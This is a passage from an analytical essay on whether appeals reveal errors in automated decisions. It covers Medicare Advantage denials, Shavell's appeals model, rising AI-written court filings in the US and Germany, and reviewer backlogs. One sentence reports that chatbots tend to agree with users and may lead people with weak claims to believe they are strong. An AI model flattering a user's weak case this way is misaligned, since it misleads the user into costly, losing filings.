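HHS OIG published two more reports in June 2026 on requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers inpatient rehabilitation, as well as long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious conditions.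 The appeal and denial rates below are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column uses the same formula as above.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Range for the share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–95% |
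| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–36% |

The 95% for nursing facilities is not comparable to the 13% from the earlier audit, because it is a share of only the denials people chose to appeal, while the 13% is a share of all denials. In 2026 the auditors counted denials and appeals and did not reread a sample of files.

Even so, the 95% reversal rate shows that something is going wrong in the first review of nursing facility requests, and the breakdown suggests two groups of requests an auditor could check first. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of those they handled themselves. The insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's denials on appeal. People who already lived in a nursing home had 40% of their requests denied, compared with 11% for everyone else.

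### Why an insurer changes its mind

An appeal can reverse a decision that was right on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the notes showing that simpler tests have failed. The insurer refuses, the doctor appeals with the notes, and the insurer approves. Fixing the insurer's software would not prevent the next denial of this kind, though a clearer request form might.

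An outsider who tried to separate these cases by setting aside every reversal that followed new documents would also discard real errors. One insurer in the 2022 audit refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. Her doctor appealed with additional information and got the scan approved five weeks after first asking. The auditors' panel found that the original request had contained enough evidence. The insurer's records would show a refusal, new documents and then an approval, just as they would for the doctor who forgot the notes.

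The audit allows a rough estimate of how common the forgotten notes are. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 86,193 prior authorization denials on appeal in 2018, about 5.7% of the 1.5 million they issued. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of denied requests met the rules and had the denial reversed within three months. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about half of the reversals overturned denials that were sound when the insurer made them. But the figures come from different years, and the margin of error on the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, so the true share of such reversals could be close to zero.

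Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the patient's case. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Losing there lowers the insurer's star rating, the quality score that CMS publishes. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals might find it easier to grant them than to risk a lower rating. Medicaid plans and marketplace insurers face no such automatic review, which may partly explain why they reverse fewer denials. The gap between 67% and 43% may reflect the rules for appeals as much as the quality of the first decisions.

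### Who gives up

Appeals over nursing facility denials nearly always succeed, yet people don't appeal 82% of those denials. Researchers on public services explain this by administrative burden. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2015) divides the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service or right exists and how to use it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, phone calls and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control.

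A patient recovering from a stroke faces all three at once. She has to understand a letter full of insurance terms and learn that she can appeal, which is a learning cost. She or her daughter must get records from the hospital. She also has to argue with an insurer from a hospital bed while frightened about going home. Mello and colleagues attribute the low appeal rate partly to letters that patients struggle to understand.

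The best evidence on who gives up comes from benefit applications rather than appeals. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied closures of local US Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16%, and the effect was largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. Applications fell by only 10%, so the closures also deterred people who would have been approved.

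Hurdles do not always exclude the people in greatest need, however. In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about the program and 18% of those also offered help applying. On average, the people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were less sick and qualified for smaller benefits than those who enrolled on their own.

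Both studies suggest that appellants are not a random sample of the people a system has wronged, but they disagree about the direction of the bias. A fault that mainly affects people with little education, for instance, might produce few appeals and so look minor.

Wrongful denials also seem more likely to be reversed when someone other than the patient does the work of disputing them. The 2022 audit included payment claims, where a doctor or hospital had already provided the treatment and wanted the insurer to pay. About 18% of the denied claims met the rules, and insurers had reversed roughly 35% of those denials within three months, compared with 21% for prior authorization. The margins of error are wide, but the difference is what one would expect if clinics with billing staff and their own money at stake dispute more denials than patients do. Software that drafts appeal letters now gives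 patients some of the help that billing staff give clinics.

Carroll (2025) cites a KFF survey of people with denied insurance claims, in which 24% said they could not get the recommended care and 24% said their health had declined.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Insurers approved 48.7 million Medicare Advantage requests in full in 2024, and patients had no reason to appeal any of them. If some of those approvals paid for treatment that didn't help, the patient probably did not know, and the clinic had earned a fee and had no reason to object. The cost fell on the insurer and, indirectly, on taxpayers, who do not see individual decisions. Some approvals harm an identifiable person who may object, such as a neighbour when a tower gets planning permission, but approvals of benefits, loans and insurance rarely do.

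Wrongful approvals can involve large sums. Snowbeck reported that when the 2026 reports came out, the insurers' trade group AHIP pointed to an earlier HHS OIG study of traditional Medicare. The study estimated that the programme paid $5.7 billion in 2013 for inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. An appeals database would not include those payments. Medicare Advantage insurers now deny over half of requests for the same kind of care. That history explains why an insurer might want to check these requests, though it does not justify any particular denial.

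Counting reversals can make a less accurate system look better than a more accurate one, because people who are wrongly approved have little reason to appeal. Suppose two systems each decide 1,000 requests. The first wrongly denies 40 people and wrongly approves 10. The second wrongly denies 10 and wrongly approves 200. If one in ten of the wrongly denied people appeals and wins, the first system has four decisions reversed and the second has one. The second looks better by this count, even though it makes 210 errors and the first makes 50.

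Who appeals also affects how an organisation corrects its software. If it changes a rule only when appeals succeed, every change makes approval easier, and no appeal will show that the rule has become too lax. Training a model on past decisions creates the opposite problem. Mello and colleagues warn that models trained this way can treat an insurer's past denials as "true" signals that the care was inappropriate. Every wrongful denial that nobody appealed would then enter the training data as a correct decision, and the model would learn to repeat it.

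### Making the harmed do the work

For McCubbins and Schwartz, one advantage of fire-alarm oversight is that citizens, not Congress, bear the burden of supplying information. The objection to using appeals as oversight is that it unfairly puts this burden on people the system has already harmed, when they are least able to bear it.

In health care, patients lose time even when they win their appeals. A denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes the auditors' warning that patients who wait longer for rehabilitation after a brain injury tend to recover less, and that extra days in hospital bring a higher risk of infections and falls. The objection is even stronger if the organisation benefits when people don't appeal. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance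 business, reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed, according to the senators' letter. At that rate, the first decision does little to sort patients by medical need. Whether a denied patient gets covered depends mostly on whether they appeal, and the insurer saves money on those who don't. The figures are consistent with UnitedHealthcare intending this, but they don't prove it.

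Audits can come too late to help the people whose cases they examine. HHS OIG published its audit of June 2019 denials in April 2022, too late to get any of those patients a scan. People will need a way to contest their own decisions however good the audits are, so they will be doing the work of appealing anyway. When an appeal reveals a problem, the organisation can spare others that work by looking for everyone else affected, as Michigan eventually did.

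A single complaint can sometimes lead an insurer to correct its software. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because its system found no authorization for that date. The clinic sent a screenshot of the authorization. The insurer found that its software had misread the authorized dates and said it had updated the system. The complaint took the clinic a few minutes, and other patients' claims should no longer be denied for the same reason.

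This reply depends on the organisation acting on what it learns, and UnitedHealthcare's record on nursing facilities is not encouraging. It denied 12.6% of requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, even though it reversed nearly every denial that people appealed. The senators have asked it how many patients won an appeal and then had the same or similar care refused again. A regulator can also step in. Massachusetts collected detailed prior authorization data from its insurers in 2025, then banned prior authorization for many services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy. Patients there no longer have to appeal prior authorization denials for those services.

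## What cheaper appeals do to their number and quality

Few Medicare Advantage patients appealed when their insurer refused to cover a nursing facility stay, although nearly every appeal succeeded. Software that explains a denial letter and drafts an appeal removes part of the work that deterred them, so more people should now appeal. Whether the extra appeals make a faulty system easier to spot depends on who files them.

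### The cost of appealing as a filter

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why legal systems let the losing party decide whether a higher court reviews a case, instead of spending the money on better trials. Shavell's answer was that losing parties have information about mistakes that the higher court lacks. Appealing takes time and money, which deters people with a bad case because they expect to lose, but people with a good case still appeal. The higher court can therefore correct many mistakes by reviewing only a fraction of the cases.

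The argument is easy to put into numbers. Someone who simply wants to come out ahead appeals when

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of appealing

Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and winning an appeal is worth $500. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful denials that are appealed and 20% of the correct ones. An appeal is then worth $400 on average to someone wrongly denied and $100 to someone correctly denied.

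| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | Appeals | Merit share | Appeals won | Wrong decisions left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | 100 |
| $150 | Only the wronged | 100 | 100% | 80 | 20 |
| $20 | Everyone | 1,000 | 10% | 260 | 200 |

Cutting the cost of an appeal from $450 to $150 only helps, because every appeal is against a wrongful denial and reviewers correct 80 of them. Cutting it again to $20 leads 900 more people to appeal, all of whom were correctly denied. Reviewers then have ten times the work and wrongly reverse 180 correct decisions, so the agency ends up with more errors than if nobody had appealed.

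Lowering the cost of filing reveals errors at first, but lowering it further makes them harder to find. At $20, the 100 wrongful denials are still among the appeals, but anyone looking for a common cause has to pick them out from 900 others. The reversal rate also falls from 80% to 26%, which an agency could take as a sign that its decisions had improved, even though they had not changed.

### When the filter works

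With these reviewers, the filter works as long as appealing costs between 20% and 80% of what is at stake. For a $50 parking fine, that means $10 to $40. If the cost of appealing falls from $150 to $20, people who were wrongly fined start to appeal, while others still don't. For $20,000 of rehabilitation, the range is $4,000 to $16,000, far more than the cost of a letter, so that cost never kept weak cases out. AI should therefore do most to reveal the errors in small decisions that people used to put up with.

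Accurate review also deters weak appeals. If reviewers reversed only 2% of correct denials, an appeal without merit would be worth $10 in the example, and nobody would file one even if it cost only $20. But reviewers would have to be extremely accurate to deter weak appeals that cost 12p, the reported cost of the AI-written council tax appeal. If winning were worth £100, they could reverse no more than about one in 800 correct decisions.

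The example gives everyone the same costs, which is unrealistic. If 50 of the 100 wronged people were ill and an appeal cost them $450 worth of effort, only the other 50, whose cost is $150, would appeal. A tool that cut everyone's cost to $20 would bring in the 50 missing cases along with 900 weak ones. If the software's fault mainly harms people who are ill, the earlier appeals would have contained little evidence of it, so the larger set would be more useful despite its weak cases.

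The example also assumes that people know their chances. Michigan's claimants had large penalties at stake and usually won if they appealed, but tens of thousands never did. A cheaper letter does not help someone who has not seen the notice. The 180 reversals of correct decisions may also not all be mistakes, since some people may win by adding a document they forgot the first time.

Shavell assumed that reviewers look only at the case itself and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. The legal scholar Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, and Shavell defended the model in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). The assumption matters because if only people with good cases appealed, a reviewer who knew this could grant every appeal without reading it, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal. UnitedHealthcare is close to that point with nursing facility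 care. It reversed 99.7% of the denials that people appealed, so almost any patient it refuses would do well to appeal, whatever the merits of the case.

### Lawsuits without lawyers in the United States

The best evidence on how AI affects the number and quality of claims comes from general court filings. Most of these disputes don't involve automated decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about appeals against such decisions.

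Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases in which at least one side had no lawyer made up about 11% of the total for almost two decades, and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their number rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat. This suggests that many of the new litigants would not otherwise have gone to court, though some may have given up lawyers who then took on other clients.

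These cases also generate more paperwork. A federal court's docket for a case lists everything the parties file and the judge orders. In the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87%, which accounts for most of the increase. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, who can use AI too.

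Shah and Levy looked for AI directly by running a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. Because the sample includes complaints written by lawyers and has too few from people without one, the share of self-represented people who use AI could well be higher than 18%.

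Shah and Levy found little sign of the collapse in success rates that a move from the $150 row of the example to the $20 row would imply. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after it. Settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because the total doubled, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement does not prove that a claim was good, since defendants sometimes pay to avoid the cost of fighting the case, but the figures don't suggest that the new cases are mostly worthless.

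One possible reason is the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit, which AI does not reduce. Courts waive it for people who cannot afford it, but the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared, according to *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026). Most of the newcomers therefore still had to weigh a substantial cost against their chances of winning.

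### Do AI-written complaints do worse?

Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints that looked AI-written with others, using about 12,800 complaints by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and in a mixed category of disputes under federal statutes. The study scored each text for three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the increase in high scores is a better sign of AI use than their total. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

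The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the finished flagged cases, compared with 53.6% of the other finished cases. Among the few cases that reached a clear judgment, flagged complaints won 6.4% and the others won 8.4%. Those percentages work out to three wins in 47 cases and 28 in 333, so the difference could easily be chance.

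This conflicts less with Shah and Levy's stable outcomes than it seems to, because only about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged. A 7.5-point gap for that group would raise the overall dismissal rate by about 1.3 points, which would be hard to see in the quarterly figures.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add legal polish without the specific facts a judge needs, or that people may file weaker cases because drafting is easier, as Shavell's filter would predict. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so someone with a poor claim may end up thinking it is strong. In the worked example, people who wrongly believed they had an 80% chance of winning would appeal even at $150. A flattering chatbot could therefore stop the cost of appealing from filtering out weak claims, even if that cost stayed the same.

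The comparison cannot separate these explanations or show that AI made any particular complaint worse. People with weak cases may be less able to find a lawyer and so more likely to use a chatbot. Many recent lawsuits are also still open, and those that end early are often the ones judges dismiss.

AI seems to have led new people to file complaints. In 79% of the flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. But the fall in fee waivers suggests that the newcomers were not mainly the poorest, so AI may not have removed the bias in who complains.

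The federal cases most like an appeal against an automated decision did not surge. In Social Security cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points. Shah and Levy put court reviews of Social Security decisions and of employers' benefit denials in their "complex" group, where the share of people without lawyers barely changed. These cases require a person to find a legal error in an existing record, which is harder to do with a chatbot than telling one's own story. Appeals to the agency are usually earlier and simpler, so they may follow a pattern closer to that of the civil rights complaints.

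### Did AI cause the rise?

A commentary published by Georgetown University's law school, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, argues that Shah and Levy's data cannot support the claim that AI is driving the increase. Filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as they recovered from a pandemic dip. Household debt was also growing, and people short of money are less able to pay a lawyer. The commentary notes that the number of self-represented cases rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. The largest recent jump came in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

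Shah and Levy argue only that the timing and pattern are hard to explain without AI. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare against.

The debt explanation fits part of the pattern badly. People who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, which should produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,900, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled to 39,167. Weaker enforcement fits better because it would produce more plaintiffs, especially in civil rights and consumer cases. But it cannot account for much of the increase in 2024, which came before the change of government.

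The Georgetown commentary also criticises the AI detector because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not include legal documents. Such tools sometimes flag the writing of people who learned English as a second language. Shah and Levy's own check partly addresses these concerns, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. If the detector missed AI text that somebody had reworded, the 18% figure would be too low. The commentary also wrongly describes all 1,600 sampled complaints as coming from people without lawyers.

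AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise in self-represented lawsuits, but the data do not show how much. An agency that noticed a jump in appeals would face the same uncertainty. Before chatbots, a jump suggested that something had changed in the agency's decisions, but now it may only mean that appealing has become easier.

### More cases and fewer wins in Germany

Germany's social courts are closer to the subject, because they hear disputes about benefits, pensions and public health insurance. Someone who disagrees with a job centre, the office that pays basic income support to jobseekers, first files an objection with the job centre and can then sue, which is free for benefit claimants.

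Job centres received 501,667 objections in 2025, about 18% more than the year before, and people filed 53,164 lawsuits against them, about 9% more, according to osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and Lawsuits Surge in Germany*. The rise sped up in 2026, with objections from January to July up 31% on the same months of 2025, lawsuits up 19% and urgent court applications up 125%, according to figures published by welfare and lawyers' groups and reported in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026).

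The courts' annual reports for 2025 allow a comparison of filings and results. The figures below come from Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*, the Sächsisches Landessozialgericht's *Jahrespressebericht der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025* and, for North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes Detmold, JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*.

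| Courts | Cases filed, change from 2024 | Cases completed, change from 2024 | Claimants' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detmold | +11.3% | +6.7% | 37.07% to 33.8% of completed lawsuits |
| Saxony, three courts | +8.2% | −2.2% | 23.35% to 21.22% of lawsuits decided by a ruling |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits only | +9.3% | −5.0% | Not given for both years |

The court in Detmold did not complete enough extra cases in 2025 to make up for its lower success rate. It completed about 5,690 lawsuits in 2024 and 5,889 in 2025, excluding urgent applications. If each year's success rate applied to all of that year's lawsuits, the number of people who won at least in part fell from about 2,110 to 1,990.

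Saxony's claimants won 756 of the 3,563 lawsuits that ended in a ruling in 2025, or about 21%. The number of rulings in 2024 is missing, but the number of wins rose in 2025 only if there were fewer than about 3,240 rulings in 2024. That is unlikely, because the courts completed more cases overall in 2024 than in 2025. The 21% rate leaves out cases that ended without a ruling, including 1,403 in which the authority conceded.

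So the number of successful claims probably fell slightly in both places while filings rose. This is almost no evidence about the new filings, however, because lawsuits took 19.4 months on average in both Detmold and Saxony, so most of those that finished in 2025 began in 2023 or 2024. The Sozialgericht Duisburg, another court in North Rhine-Westphalia, dates its sharp rise in AI-written urgent applications to the second half of 2025. Many lawsuits from that period will not finish until 2027. Saxony's success rate was also falling before then, from 26.34% in 2022.

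Courts decide urgent applications in one or two months, so their outcomes are known sooner. Claimants in Saxony won 24.42% of the urgent cases that ended in a ruling in 2025, down from 26.05% in 2024. With 905 such rulings in 2025, the difference may be due to chance. At least in Saxony, the early evidence doesn't show a collapse in quality.

### What the German courts say about AI

The Sozialgericht Duisburg received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, 53% more than in 2024, many of them from people without a lawyer. The court attributes much of the increase to freely available AI, which people use to overcome language barriers or because they cannot find a specialist lawyer. The resulting letters are often very long, and some rely on invented laws or judgments. ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reported that urgent cases at a northern German court had more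 than doubled in a year, an increase also linked to AI.

In Hesse, cases at the social courts rose by 19% in 2025 and were 46% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) says that litigants often describe events that did not happen and trust AI's legal opinion over the court's. It also argues that free lawsuits lack a corrective, because nobody has to weigh the cost against the chance of winning. The missing corrective is the filter Shavell describes.

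The court also describes lawyers as a second filter. They tell clients when a case is hopeless and present the other cases briefly. But they are hard to find at the fees the law allows. According to Sell, a lawyer receives €102 for handling an objection under the state's legal advice scheme. People on basic income support cannot pay more, so they turn to a chatbot, which writes the letter but may not warn them if their case is hopeless.

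AI is only part of the explanation here too. The Hessian court mentions the weak economy and the cost of living, and the study behind the 2026 job centre figures cites growing financial pressure on people with low incomes. The welfare groups say job centres have become harsher. Claimants also have good grounds fairly often. In 2025 between a quarter and a third of completed objections against job centres succeeded at least in part, and 51% of the successful ones were due to an error or omission by the administration. The other 49% would be weak evidence of faults in the job centres' procedures.

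The recent increase in filings also looks less dramatic over a longer period. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received 66,308 lawsuits in 2025, fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021. Hesse's 20,330 cases in 2025 were well below the 27,879 in 2018. But filings are now rising faster than before, and each one takes longer to read.

Even during this rise, the Duisburg court could trace some disputes to a common cause. It received many cases, mostly urgent, about nursery assistants for children with disabilities after the regional authority changed how it approved them. Another group of disputes concerned funeral costs and appeared to result from the city's new limits on reimbursement. Neither change was necessarily an error, and the court does not say that software was involved. But a change in one rule produced a cluster of cases on one subject, which a general increase in AI-written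 letters would not do.

### Services that write the appeal

A chatbot will help with any claim its user describes. Claimable and Counterforce Health, two American companies, offer a narrower service for patients whose health insurer has refused to cover a treatment.

The patient gives the software the denial letter, medical records and the terms of the insurance plan. The software identifies the insurer's stated reason, such as that the patient has not tried a cheaper drug first. It looks up the criteria the insurer is supposed to apply and checks the records for evidence that the patient meets them. If the records show that the cheaper drug failed, the software includes that fact and the date in the appeal letter. It also adds the patient's own account and medical studies or guidelines that support the treatment. The patient or the doctor can correct the draft before it goes to the insurer.

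The letter starts from a specific reason and specific facts, so it addresses the weakness Cohen-Sasson suspected in AI-written complaints. It also spares the patient some of the work of learning how to appeal and preparing the paperwork.

The companies report success rates of 70% to 75%, but these are their own figures for selected cases and do not show that their letters work better than others. Patients choose to use the service, and a service can concentrate on treatments and denials it knows how to win. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of all appealed denials in 2024, with or without AI. A 70% rate would be more impressive in marketplace plans, where insurers reversed 43% of appeals in 2025, but the comparison would still need patients with the same kinds of denial.

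Selection might itself be useful. A service that turns away hopeless cases filters appeals better than the effort of writing a letter used to, because it looks at the evidence and not at how much work the patient can manage. A company has the strongest incentive to turn these cases away if it loses money on failed appeals. One that earns a fee for every letter has a reason to write as many as possible.

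### How to test the effect directly

A direct test would keep one automated decision system's rules fixed. The agency or insurer would offer an AI tool with the denial letter to a random half of the people it denied, and record who used the tool and who appealed. Random choice would remove the problem with the court studies, because the economy and the government's policies would affect both halves equally.

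Independent specialists would then have to re-examine the denials, including those nobody appealed, because reversals alone do not show what share of appeals had merit. They would have to do this without knowing who had been offered the tool.

If 10% of 2,000 denials were wrong, each half would contain about 100 wrongly denied people. In the half without the tool, perhaps 10 of them would appeal, along with 40 people whose denials were correct, for a merit share of 20%. If the tool raised these numbers to 40 and 100, appeals would reveal more errors and the merit share would rise to 29%. If it raised them to 40 and 600, the merit share would fall to 6%, and reviewers would have to read nearly 13 times as many appeals to find four times as many errors. The specialists would need to read most of the 2,000 files, because a sample of 250, the size of the 2019 Medicare Advantage audit, would contain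 only about 25 wrongful denials.

The test could also measure oversight itself. The researchers would need a system with a known fault that affects some of the denied people. They would give the appeals from each half to a separate team of analysts, tell neither team what the fault was, and see which team found it first.

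## What happens when reviewers are overwhelmed

Software that writes appeals saves time for the person appealing, but somebody still has to read and decide each appeal. If an office receives more appeals than it can decide, a rise in appeals can reduce the number of wronged people it helps, even when more wronged people appeal.

### An office with a fixed number of reviewers

Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month and its reviewers never make mistakes. If it receives 950, of which 400 are justified, it decides every appeal and corrects all 400 wrong decisions.

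Then AI makes appealing easier. Filings rise to 1,500 a month, of which 500 are justified, so 100 more wronged people are appealing. The office can still decide only 1,000. If it takes them in random order, it reaches about 333 of the justified appeals, or two thirds, and the backlog grows by 500 appeals each month. After a year 6,000 people are waiting, and 2,000 of them have justified appeals. Taking appeals in order of arrival would not help, because the share of justified appeals would be the same and someone who appealed at the end of that year would wait six months.

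Once the office is full, the number of wronged people it helps each month is:

decisions per month × merit share

The surge cut the share of justified appeals from 42% to 33%, so the office helps fewer people. If the share had stayed at 42%, the office would have corrected about 421 decisions a month, though the backlog would still have grown. To keep correcting 400 a month, it would need 200 of the 550 extra appeals to be justified, but in the example only 100 are.

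Longer appeals can do as much damage as a larger number of appeals. If the office still receives 950 appeals but each takes 25% longer to review, it can decide only 800, and it corrects about 337 wrong decisions.

| Situation | Appeals filed | Justified appeals filed | Appeals decided | Justified appeals decided | Monthly growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 950 | 400 | 950 | 400 | 0 |
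| Surge, random order | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 333 | 500 |
| Surge, 20% more capacity | 1,500 | 500 | 1,200 | 400 | 300 |
| Surge, 50% more capacity | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Surge, promising appeals first | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 438 | 500 |
| No surge, longer appeals | 950 | 400 | 800 | 337 | 150 |

Hiring 20% more reviewers only gets the office back to helping 400 people. With 50% more, it helps all 500, as defenders of the surge hoped.

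Triage, a quick sort before the full review, can also reverse the result. Suppose a clerk or a program picks out 80% of the justified appeals and, by mistake, 30% of the others. The office decides all 700 of these appeals, 400 of which are justified. It uses its remaining 300 decisions on a random draw from the other 800 appeals, which include 100 justified ones, and finds about 38 of those, for a total of about 438. With a worse sorter, which picked out 60% of the justified appeals and 40% of the rest, the total would be only 375.

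But triage can hide a new fault. Suppose that 80 of the 100 justified appeals the sorter misses come from a recent software error, which produces appeals unlike any that have succeeded before. In random order the office would decide about 53 of them a month. With triage it decides 30, and it would decide none if it never looked at the unpromising pile. The office corrects more decisions overall but sees fewer of the appeals that could reveal the error.

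### How common are the surges?

Schmitz and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to find offices in this position, with a collection of 84 surges. They looked at 13 areas of government, including courts, benefits and tax, in 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might have affected. The collection includes only services with a specific feature that AI could make easier to use, evidence that demand had changed, and a government source or reputable outsider that attributed the change to AI. Language models gathered the evidence and a person checked every case. Fewer than one in 20 services met all three conditions, and the attribution requirement excluded the most.

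The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, and the requests became longer or more complex in 90%. In 34 of the 84 cases, only the complexity rose (last row of the table above). Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

These percentages describe the collected cases, not public services in general. The collection includes only surges that somebody had already blamed on AI, so it cannot test whether AI caused them. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a tick-box form, which probably inflates the share of cases with complex requests. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and changes in policy or the economy also affect demand. For these reasons, Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim.

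They argue that the cases, taken together, are evidence that AI contributed to the surges in submissions, because otherwise many officials must have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the officials had all read the same news about chatbots, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame an outside cause. On the other hand, the collection could understate AI's role, since it leaves out any surge that nobody thought to connect with AI.

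The evidence for a single British complaints body can be thin. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, used information requests to get monthly figures from a dozen bodies and found a broad rise over three years, but none seemed to have formally analysed what part AI played. An organisation of council lawyers told the Guardian that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and that the longest it knew of had about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above its previous peak. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* described caseworkers with growing workloads and no extra money.

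### A surge with mostly good complaints

England's Housing Ombudsman, which settles disputes between tenants and social landlords, is about the size of the office in the example. It made 2,846 decisions between January and March 2026, or about 950 a month, according to its *Q4 Quarterly Data 2025-26*. Most of its cases concern repairs, so they are weak evidence about automated decisions, but its queue works the same way.

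The ombudsman accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020–21 and more than 13,000 in 2025–26, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026). Its decisions rose by about 320% over the same period, but cases rose by nearly 500%, so the backlog kept growing. Without further action, it expected more than 21,000 open cases by the end of 2027–28. It attributed the growth to higher standards for landlords and to tenants taking more complaints through the second stage of their landlords' procedures, and did not name AI as a cause.

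Turning complaints away would have been a poor answer to this surge, because most of them were sound. The Housing Ombudsman upheld 71% in 2024–25, according to its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*. At that rate, in about 700 of every 1,000 cases left waiting, the landlord owes the tenant something.

The Housing Ombudsman (2026) chose mainly to add capacity, announcing almost 80 more caseworkers. It is also shortening investigations of low-risk cases and investing in AI. It aims to make nearly 20,000 decisions in 2026–27, 92% more than the year before, while cutting the average cost of a case from £3,020 in 2023–24 to £1,730. But it also expects 60% more cases, which would bring the total to about 21,000, so the backlog would still grow slightly.

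Landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman's work through an annual fee, which rose from £8.03 to £9.64 per home. Tenants pay nothing. Ten landlords account for 30% of the open cases but only 23% of the homes, so they pay less than their share of the work. The Ombudsman is looking into fees that reward good complaint handling. Such a fee, unlike the current one, would save money for a landlord that fixed the cause of its complaints.

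### A surge that discredited the data

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, surged much more, from 352,400 in 2019 to 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. Lenders' software uses credit reports to decide on applications, so an error in one report can cause a series of wrong refusals.

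The bureau passes most complaints to the company, usually within a day, instead of judging them itself. The company has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer, so much of the extra work fell on the companies. The three national credit reporting agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed 1.3 million complaints in 2024 with relief other than money, such as correcting a report. In 2025 they closed 2.1 million this way, according to a June 2026 statement by the CFPB. Complaints to the bureau roughly doubled, while closures with this kind of relief rose by about 60%. The extra complaints were less likely on average to bring such relief, but many more people got a change.

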